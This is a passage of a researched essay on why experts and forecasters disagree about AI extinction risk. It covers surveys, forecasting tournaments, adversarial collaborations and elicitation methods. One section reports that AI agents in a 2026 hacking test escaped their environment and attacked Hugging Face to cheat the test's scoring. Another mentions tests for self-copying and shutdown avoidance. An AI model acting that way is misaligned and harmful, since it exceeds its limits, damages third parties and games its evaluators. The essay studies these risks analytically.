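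Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, though the relationship is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that view. It had almost no correlation (0.09) with the view that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

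A small group of safety researchers could account for most of the −0.23 correlation. They made up about 9% of the sample, and most came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. On a five-point scale, they agreed much less than the others that people overstate the risks (1.6 compared with about 3.3). If they also scored two points higher on familiarity, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the correlation across the whole sample would be about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference among the other experts.

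The direction of causation is also unclear. Reading about instrumental convergence may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about it. Someone who considers AI takeover absurd has little reason to learn the vocabulary, just as most people who reject astrology never learn its terms.

Field also had each person read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about technology, including one from the Bill Joy essay that helped spread the fear of grey goo, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the warnings had a clear effect. But only 87 people were left at that stage, about 22 per passage, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes' reading is also a poor test of the effect of knowing a literature.

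People who have read the literature may still rely on someone else's conclusion. In October 2022, Sam Clarke and a colleague asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whom they deferred to on AI timelines, meaning estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. Two of the most common answers were Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on the question for the funder Open Philanthropy, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy and drew heavily on her report. A user who deferred to both and was reassured by their agreement was partly counting Cotra's view twice. The survey had only 91 respondents, all volunteers, so the exact proportions don't mean much.

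Researchers inside AI companies may know things that outsiders don't. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. They may have better information, or worried people may have been more likely to join early and stay long enough to be promoted, since the company's founders were worried about AI from the start. The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected that some of the messaging was marketing before the companies sold shares to the public.

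Interviews with insiders have the same difficulty. Smartmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes videos of 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%. Palisade Research, the nonprofit behind the videos, found people through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative.

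Some of this disagreement may reflect where people work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews about whether AI systems could soon improve themselves at an accelerating rate. Academics tended to be more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but they also chose to work at places whose plans depend on rapid progress.

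### An hour's talk at Harvard

Most surveys poll each person only once, so they can't show anyone changing their mind. In their Harvard survey, Kestin and Soares polled people twice, and the average estimate rose by about six points after Soares's talk. The average rose by 12 points among people who had heard a little about the arguments beforehand and by 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount, but fell by four among self-described experts.

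Before the event, people's familiarity with the arguments had no significant relationship to their estimates. Afterwards, people who were more familiar with the arguments tended to give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.25), because the newcomers had raised theirs and the others mostly hadn't. This doesn't fit well with the idea that ignorance explains scepticism, although the audience for a talk on extinction probably included few sceptics.

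The newcomers may have learned something the others already knew. The experts may also have known replies that nobody gave in the room. Kestin himself raised one such reply, that language models learn from human writing and so might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better placed to appreciate such points, but only two experts changed their answers, so this is a guess.

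The average rise is less precise than it looks because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the analysis treated each answer as the middle of its range. A move from 59% to 61% therefore counted as a 20-point rise, while a move from 41% to 59% counted as no change. If the 29 people who went up and the six who went down had each moved by exactly 20 points, the mean would have risen by 5.2 points, fairly close to the actual 6.4, so most of them probably moved only one range.

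The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%, and newcomers' confidence rose most. Confidence tended to rise among the same people whose estimates rose, which Kestin and Soares take as evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. But the students in Zurich who saw one another's guesses also became more confident, without becoming reliably more accurate.

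The study had no control group, so it can't show how the same audience would have answered after an hour on another subject. A better design would randomly send half the volunteers to a talk on another danger, or to a talk by someone who thinks Soares is wrong, and poll everyone again a month later. The anonymous polling limited Soares's influence over the answers, and the paper describes most of the study's weaknesses, but the study would be more convincing if someone with no book to promote had run it.

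On arrival, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls that used the same statement. The undergraduates answered two years earlier, so events in between may explain part of the difference, but most of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

### Who saw AI progress coming

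In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted how well AI systems would do on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best system to solve 12.7% of the problems by June 2022 and that many considered a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best system solved about 50%.

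Steinhardt made his own forecasts for a later contest. The 2023 result on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so progress was slightly slower than his median forecast. On MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge, the result was above his median, at the 66th percentile. Other forecasters in that contest still underestimated progress, so having made that mistake once doesn't seem to have been enough to correct them.

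The tournament provides a larger test, with 38 of its questions resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. For the score AI reached on the MATH benchmark, superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance, and experts 21.4%.

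Participants expected too much progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and making hydrogen cheaply, so a failure to imagine new technology doesn't fully explain why they underestimated AI. AI's abilities improved faster than even the worried experts expected.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* says that experts underestimated progress more than forecasters did. This seems to contradict the tournament's results, but the two groups of experts were different. Many of the paper's experts were machine-learning researchers who told AI Impacts in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, that it would take years for AI to write a high school history essay. The tournament's experts included more people who worked on the dangers of AI. So those people may have forecast AI progress better than both ordinary AI researchers and superforecasters.

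That would be limited evidence in the community's favour. The tournament's AI questions all depended largely on whether progress was about to speed up, so four correct answers may be little stronger evidence than one. Someone who guessed that it would speed up could have done well on all of them in 2025, even if they had predicted rapid progress every year since 1970.

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions. The median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. But the experts expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*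 (2026) reports that the panel's median expert thought AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. As these questions come due, it will become clearer whether the experts expected too little progress or the executives too much.

### A worry that partly came true

Forecasts about test scores concern what AI systems will be able to do. People in AI safety also made a claim about behavior, that a capable system might pursue its goal by means its makers had forbidden. For years, the evidence for this came mostly from thought experiments and staged tests.

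In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks on their own, in a supposedly isolated environment. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. According to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, the researchers running the test didn't know at the time, and other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. Outside investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could cheat it, according to Smartmania.

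The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes the incident as partly what worried people had long feared. The agents acted together, outside their limits, against a real company. But they were trying to do well on a test people had given them, and the investigators' account doesn't suggest that they wanted power or feared a shutdown. People also found out and stepped in.

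The incident therefore counts most strongly against reassuring claims about control. In Field's survey, 37% of experts agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own. They could reply that the agents only pursued a goal people had set, but a tool that breaks into another company to achieve its users' goal isn't very reassuring. The incident is much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone.

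How much an incident like this should change someone's estimate depends on how likely they thought it was beforehand, both if the world was heading for takeover and if it wasn't. Suppose a woman gives takeover a 10% chance. She thinks the incident had an 80% chance of happening by 2026 if the world was heading for takeover, and a 40% chance otherwise. The incident should double her odds and raise her estimate to 18%. The reading group's estimate rose by the same amount, but hers rose in response to an event. If she had put the second figure at 70%, because she thought careless companies would probably have such accidents anyway, her estimate should rise only to about 11%.

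She would need to have chosen those figures before July 2026, because after an incident a worried person can easily remember having predicted it, and a sceptic can decide that it was always likely and means nothing. Most of the earlier warnings had no dates or probabilities attached, so nobody can score them the way the institute scored the mathematics forecasts.

### From next year to 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no clear relationship between how accurately people forecast short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction. Relying on the most accurate short-term forecasters therefore wouldn't clearly favour a higher or lower estimate of extinction risk.

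Short-term questions also test only part of what an estimate for 2100 depends on. Suppose a superforecaster gives an 80% chance that AI surpasses people by 2100, a 5% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 10% chance that losing control leads to extinction. Multiplying these gives a 0.4% chance of extinction, close to the superforecasters' median. If AI's mathematical results then convinced her that it is certain to surpass people, her estimate would rise only to 0.5%. To reach the AI experts' 3%, she would have to raise her estimate of the chance that people lose control or the chance that this leads to extinction, and no benchmark score measures either.

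Faster progress could still affect the other two steps, because it leaves people less time to make AI safe. Someone who thinks that safety research needs 30 years should worry much more if AI surpasses people in ten. But this argument depends on how fast safety research can go, which the tournament's scored questions didn't test.

Waiting won't settle which group is right either. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction from AI through 2100, and the AI experts gave it 97%. If humanity survives, that outcome will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. Someone who started out giving each group a 50% chance of being right would then give the superforecasters 50.7%.

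## Trials of exchange between people who disagree

Groups that disagree about AI can talk to each other now, whereas waiting until 2100 won't show which of them is right. If discussion within a community has pushed its estimate too high or too low, informed outsiders ought to be able to find the mistake. Researchers have tried several kinds of exchange between people who disagree.

An exchange can lead to convergence, greater accuracy or mutual understanding, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. Suppose a worried researcher gives AI takeover a 20% chance and a sceptic gives it 0.1%. If both say 5% after a month of discussion, their views have converged, but they haven't necessarily become more accurate, because the evidence might support a figure close to where one of them started. If they instead keep their original numbers but learn to explain each other's reasons so well that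 neither would correct the other's account, they have reached mutual understanding while disagreeing as much as before.

### Little persuasion in the 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts worked in mixed teams and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments. But neither group persuaded the other much, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a follow-up project.

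The groups' short-term forecasts were often fairly close. For example, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Both dates were too late. Despite their similar views of the next decade, the groups still disagreed about the century.

Participants and readers suggested several reasons for the lack of persuasion. Scott Alexander thought that many participants had never encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion wasn't enough to absorb them when there were a dozen other questions to answer. One participant, Damien Laird, noticed his team posting fewer comments as the tournament went on. Another, Peter McCluskey, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that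 he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who considered recent AI advances hype. As a result, he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed with them.

### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute ran its follow-up, an adversarial collaboration, in April and May 2023, partly to test these explanations. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find questions or tests that bear on their dispute. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Risk Analysis*, describes the project.

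Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics who in the tournament had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted 11 people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

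Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

The sceptics prepared by reading essays on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. Between calls they argued on an online forum, and most sceptics also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

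By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap had shrunk by about a fifth in percentage points, but the concerned group's median was still 167 times the sceptics'. It isn't clear that the sceptics became more worried as a group, because their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Most of this small movement probably didn't come from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three said this was because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk, at a time when GPT-4 was new and in the news. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, which could have come from the discussions. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to takeovers that fell short of it, and the last gave no reason. A comparison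 group of concerned people who followed the same news but never met the sceptics would have shown how much the project contributed.

This result counts against the idea that isolation explains the disagreement. If the concerned participants had high estimates mainly because they rarely met good sceptics, eight weeks with good sceptics should have lowered those estimates by more. Likewise, 80 hours on the arguments should have raised the sceptics' estimates if those were low mainly because the sceptics had never studied the arguments.

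The result also counts against the simplest version of the idea that dwelling on an event makes it seem likely. The sceptics spent the equivalent of two working weeks on AI catastrophe, and their estimates barely rose. But they were also rehearsing objections, which is roughly what worked for the baseball fans who explained a second team's victory. The researchers had also picked people who disagreed strongly and could defend their views. Such people may be the hardest to move, whereas a newcomer to a reading group has no settled view or list of objections.

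### What the participants understood and expected

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap that remained:

- The groups hadn't engaged with each other enough to understand the arguments.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen over the longer term.
- They had deeper disagreements that went beyond AI.

To check whether the groups understood each other, the researchers asked everyone to name the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' main arguments were that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk rests on theory. The concerned participants listed much the same arguments for the sceptics' side. The sceptics also did well at describing the other side's case, which included rapid progress, the difficulty of making AI systems safe,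 and companies' incentives to be careless. But they put much more emphasis than the concerned participants did on precaution, the argument that people should prepare for a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely.

Rosenberg and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. That seems right, but some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and the researchers themselves judged how well the summaries matched. A stricter test would mix summaries of a group's views written by its own members with summaries written by its opponents, and ask members of the group to pick out the ones their opponents wrote.

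Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the gap either. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Everyone then spent ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four. The crux that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

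More of the agreement expected from this crux comes from the concerned group than from the sceptics. The concerned group's median estimate would drop from 25% to about 23% if 2030 passed without testers finding these abilities. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if testers did find them, but saw only a 1% chance of that. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 got out of their test environment, but that doesn't show that they could have survived an attempt to shut them down. Asking the same 22 people for their estimates again now would be informative.

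A sceptic with a very low estimate contradicts herself if she expects to change it much. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also think there is a 20% chance that she will raise her estimate to 1% by 2030. That possibility alone would contribute 0.2 × 1% = 0.2% to her present estimate, twice the figure she gave. So a failure to find one question that would move the sceptics a lot, on average, is partly a result of their low starting estimates, and doesn't mean that nothing could persuade them.

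People also weren't very good at predicting what would change their minds. The concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but a few then lowered their estimates substantially because policymakers were paying attention. The researchers also asked what participants' estimates would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group's median for that case was 37% in the ten-minute forecasts and 17% after an hour's thought, below the group's starting estimate. Some participants may have come to think that such disasters would force governments to act.

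### Agreement over a thousand years

One participant suggested asking about longer periods and a wider range of disasters. Besides extinction, the resulting survey covered AI halving the human population or making people so miserable that they rated their lives below 4 out of 10 on average. These were the median estimates for at least one such outcome:

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
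| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours presented this result in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) as showing that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. This is a fair description. Several of the sceptics objected to being thought unconcerned, and one said that a 1% risk was high.

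Most of the apparent agreement comes from counting more kinds of disaster, and the rest from the longer period. Even at the end of the project, the concerned group's median estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Including the milder disasters, with the same deadline, reduced the ratio to less than five. Extending the deadline by nine centuries then reduced it to 1.3.

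The two groups also feared different disasters. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.02%. The sceptics were slightly more worried than the concerned group that people would misuse AI in ways that made life much worse (4% compared with 2%). Two groups can therefore give similar total probabilities of a bad outcome while disagreeing about which outcomes are likely.

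The groups also differed greatly on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics. Some sceptics pointed out that self-driving cars had taken much longer than expected because of rare, difficult situations, and thought other work would be similar. Some also expected robots to lag well behind software.

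The groups already shared the agreement found in these answers, so it isn't evidence that talking brought anyone closer together. Without the project, though, the participants might never have discovered that they agreed.

### Whose change of mind would count

For the median sceptic, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was what other superforecasters would think of the risk of extinction by AI. If, in 2030, the tournament's median superforecaster put that risk at 5% or more, the median sceptic would raise their own estimate of existential catastrophe to 1%, about ten times its starting level.

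The concerned group's best question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Nate Soares and Neel Nanda, would say by 2030 that their estimates had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. One sceptic said these researchers already seemed to think very differently from him, so he had little reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

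The answer to this question could even push the groups further apart, though both would get the same news. Both groups thought it more likely than not that the alignment researchers wouldn't become less worried. If that happens, some concerned participants would raise their estimates slightly, while the sceptics would keep theirs the same.

The Forecasting Research Institute offers two possible explanations for why peers matter. One is what psychologists call normative influence, in which people defer to those they know or admire. The other is informational influence, in which people assume that if those whose reasoning they trust have changed their minds by 2030, surprising new evidence must have emerged. The institute considers the second more likely, but says that telling them apart will take more research.

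Deferring to friends would be a clear case of amplification, or of attenuation among sceptics. Treating a friend's change of mind as evidence is reasonable, since nobody can follow every development, but it has a weakness when everyone does it. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. If every superforecaster waits for the median superforecaster to become more worried, the median can't move until enough of them have changed their minds for their own reasons. And if one good argument persuades six of them, a seventh may treat their changes of mind as six independent pieces of evidence.

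Researchers could separate the two readings by showing people the evidence that changed their peers' minds. If peers matter only as a sign that evidence exists, someone who has already studied that evidence should barely change her estimate when she hears that her friends found it convincing. A larger change would mean that something else is influencing her.

### Balanced briefings and mixed groups

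Voters have sometimes changed their views much more than these forecasters did. In September 2019, James Fishkin and his colleagues at Stanford held a deliberative poll called America in One Room. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, lets them study and discuss the issues, and then surveys them again. More than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend in Texas discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. They received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, talked in small mixed groups with moderators, and questioned experts from different sides. A control group answered the same survey questions without attending.

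Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that had most divided them. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. Members of each party also felt more warmly towards the other.

This is close to the opposite of what happened in Colorado, where like-minded people in each city moved further from the views of those in the other. The Texas experiment can't show whether mixing people with different views made the difference, because the voters also had balanced briefings, trained moderators, access to experts and several days to talk. A reading group that invited one sceptic for an evening would therefore reproduce only part of the method.

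The AI forecasters had many of the same advantages and hardly changed their minds, perhaps because they began with more developed views. A voter who likes the idea of savings bonds may never have heard what they would cost, so she can learn something important from one session with the briefing materials. The concerned forecasters could already list most of the sceptics' arguments. If this explanation is right, exchange should change the views of newcomers to AI risk more than those of people who have debated it for years. A deliberative poll of students who had just applied to join an AI safety group would be a good way to test this.

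Fishkin and his colleagues measured policy preferences and feelings, so their results don't show that people became more accurate. A group of voters could converge on a bad policy.

### Partisan groups that became more accurate

Accuracy can improve without any contact with the other side. In 2019, Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola tested this with factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to give different answers. People answered alone, then saw answers from others in their own party and could revise their own. Both parties became more accurate, and their answers moved closer together.

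The reason is probably the same as in the experiments with jars of sweets, where people with better guesses tended to change them less. Suppose the unemployment rate is 5%. Three Republicans guess 5%, 7% and 12%, for an average of 8%, and three Democrats guess 1%, 3% and 5%, for an average of 3%. The person in each party who guessed correctly keeps that guess. Everyone else moves halfway towards the average guess of the other two people in their party. The Republican average falls to 7.25% and the Democratic average rises to 3.5%. The gap between the parties shrinks from 5 points to 3.75, though nobody has heard from the other party.

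So a like-minded group doesn't always make its members' beliefs worse. The people in Colorado discussed political opinions face to face, whereas Becker and his colleagues had people exchange numerical estimates on factual questions. Their result, like the one from the jars of sweets, may not carry over to estimates of AI takeover.

Group labels may also matter. In a 2018 experiment by Becker, Centola and Douglas Guilbeault, liberals and conservatives who exchanged answers about a graph of Arctic sea ice interpreted it more accurately, but reminders of political identity, such as the parties' logos, could undermine the benefit. Participants in the AI collaboration knew from the start whether they were in the "concerned" or the "skeptic" group. A future trial could let participants exchange estimates and reasons anonymously before they learn who is on which side.

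### A joint statement by rivals

In April 2025, the same month "AI 2027" appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology". The essay argues that AI will transform society slowly, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. Readers soon treated the two works as opposing sides of the debate.

Later that year, writers from both sides agreed in a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds a much stronger form of AGI, which would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved how to align AI with human intentions, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to rapidly improve AI.

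Much of this is agreement about what would follow if something happened, and people who agree on that can still disagree widely about the future. Suppose two people agree that strong AGI before 2030 would bring a 20% chance of disaster, but one thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by then and the other thinks it has a 2% chance. Their estimates imply a 10% chance of disaster by this route for the first person and 0.4% for the second.

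The statement can still be useful, because people who disagree about the odds may want some of the same precautions. One sceptic in the institute's project thought that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. Not everyone would go that far, since a very expensive measure, such as halting AI development for decades, might be worthwhile at 25% and not at 1%. But reporting dangerous test results to the government would cost companies fairly little, so it could be worthwhile at either probability.

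The joint statement is weak evidence about exchange because its authors chose to write it together, nobody recorded their estimates before and after, and they left out whatever they couldn't agree on. It mostly shows that prominent opponents can describe their common ground in words both sides accept.

| Trial | Did views converge? | Did accuracy improve? | Did people understand each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
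| 2022 tournament | Not much | Researchers later scored forecasts, but didn't isolate the effect of exchange | Not tested directly |
| AI adversarial collaboration | Slightly, partly because of outside news | Unknown, and most questions run to 2030 or later | Mostly, judging by their summaries |
| America in One Room | Yes, on many divisive policies | Policy preferences have no answer key | They felt more warmly towards the other party |
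| Partisan networks | Yes | Yes, on factual questions | Not tested |
| Joint statement | No before-and-after measure | Not tested | Well enough to agree on a text |

### Why good discussions can leave people far apart

People can understand an argument and still start from different assumptions. The institute's sceptics and the concerned participants agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so the claim that humanity would suddenly end needed unusually strong evidence. The concerned participants tended to start from the extinction of many large mammals as humans spread across the world. On that comparison, the surprising claim is that people would survive alongside something much more intelligent than they are.

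One concerned participant, whom the researchers call Teshi, described how these assumptions affect the arithmetic. Sceptics usually list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are four, and each has a 20% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of extinction is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are four and each has a 90% chance, the chance of survival is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% chance of extinction.

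Both calculations are correct, and both sound modest, since the first allows a substantial chance of each failure and the second is fairly optimistic about each success. But they make different assumptions about what happens by default. In the first, humanity survives unless everything goes wrong, and in the second it survives only if everything goes right. Two people could spend weeks discussing whether one step deserves 20% or 30% without noticing this difference. They would do better to write out both lists together and ask which one leaves out more of the ways things could go.

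The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while many sceptics thought such arguments usually turn out to be wrong in practice. The researchers asked how forecasts would change if, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution. The median concerned participant's forecast would drop to 2%. The median sceptic's wouldn't change, because the theoretical problem had never worried them much. A more careful theoretical argument may therefore do little to address a sceptic's doubts. The sceptic would learn more from a demonstration of a dangerous ability.

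*Why They Disagree* examines in more detail where the arguments diverge. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI in episodes from 2018 to 2026. The models classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. The study then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, and looked for the "root" disagreements that would remain even if the speakers resolved the others.

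Causal claims made up about 29% of the premises but 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the root disagreements. Current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could help people recover from a failure.

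If this is right, exchanging facts will rarely settle the dispute. One person can correct another about how a current model performed on a test, but nobody can look up whether people would recover from the failure of a system that doesn't exist yet. Better experiments could narrow some of these causal disagreements, and some of the forecasts will eventually prove right or wrong.

The study covers only one podcast, and what guests say there may differ from the reasons that first convinced them. Three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to fill in. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196 of them, so the extraction seems good, but they didn't check the later step of deciding where two speakers disagree.

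The institute's collaboration supports Koçak and her colleagues' finding that the dispute isn't mainly about values, as they suggest, but only weakly. It asked people for probabilities, and its cruxes were forecasting questions, so a moral disagreement had few chances to show up in the results. Two people could agree that extinction has a 2% chance and still disagree about how much present benefit to give up to prevent it.

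The collaboration provides a good example of a causal dispute. Asked for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, the concerned group gave a median of 43% and the sceptics 2%. People can settle that question by waiting, but the participants disagreed about what the answer would mean. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

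## How a group can use outsiders to check its estimates

The reading group whose average estimate rose from 10% to 18% in a year could try to find out how much of that rise to keep. A sensible procedure would have eight steps:

1. Everyone privately writes down an estimate before any discussion.
2. Everyone names the sources and people they relied on.
3. The group writes out rival scenarios in equal detail.
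4. It invites outsiders who differ from its members in training, funding and social ties, and who know enough to object.
5. Each side restates the other's case.
6. The two sides look for cruxes.
7. Everyone forecasts some events in the coming year, and someone scores the forecasts.
8. Everyone gives a second private estimate, and the group records who moved and why.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure. There is fairly good evidence for private estimates and very little for some of the other steps.

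### Private estimates, before and after

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a facilitator sends round a summary of the answers, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three rounds. The forecast is the average of their last answers. Because nobody knows who said what, people can change their minds without embarrassment. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, count five studies in which Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups, one in which they did worse and one tie. They also compare Delphi with the plain average of estimates from people who never interacted. Delphi did better in twelve studies, worse in two and tied in two.

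In one experiment, Rowe and Wright showed some people the average forecast, others only the reasons behind the forecasts, and others nothing. People who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but their accuracy improved the most. The facilitator should therefore send the reading group everyone's reasons, not just the average.

A newer method, IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), lets people talk between rounds. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Each person first gives a lowest plausible figure, then a highest, then a best guess, so that they consider the extremes before settling on a number. They see one another's answers under code names, discuss them, and answer again in private. They don't have to agree, which matters because answers can converge over several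 Delphi rounds without becoming more accurate, as Hanea, Burgman and colleagues point out in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers became known within months. Of the 44 people who revised a best guess after discussion, 36 became more accurate overall and eight less accurate. The averages of six of the eight groups also improved, but only slightly. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, so a second look at the questions may explain part of the gain.

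Some of the largest improvements came from clearing up misunderstandings. One group predicted how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count per two-minute survey of a reef. All but one member said 0.5 or less, but the other answer was so high that it raised the average to about 10. After discussion the average fell to 0.32, and the true figure was 0.14. Similar confusion is likely with AI takeover, since one member may count a future in which people willingly leave decisions to AI advisers and another may not. The group should agree on a definition before anyone makes an estimate.

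Discussion could also make everyone's mistakes more alike. Hanea and colleagues report that in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011, answers within IDEA groups were about as closely correlated after discussion as before. But the tournament's questions usually had answers within a year, so people had less reason to defer to a confident colleague than they would on questions about takeover.

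Suppose the twelve members' private estimates are 2%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 15%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 34% and 40%. The average is still 18%, but the group has learned that one member thinks takeover is very unlikely, which she has never said at a meeting.

### Sources and rival futures

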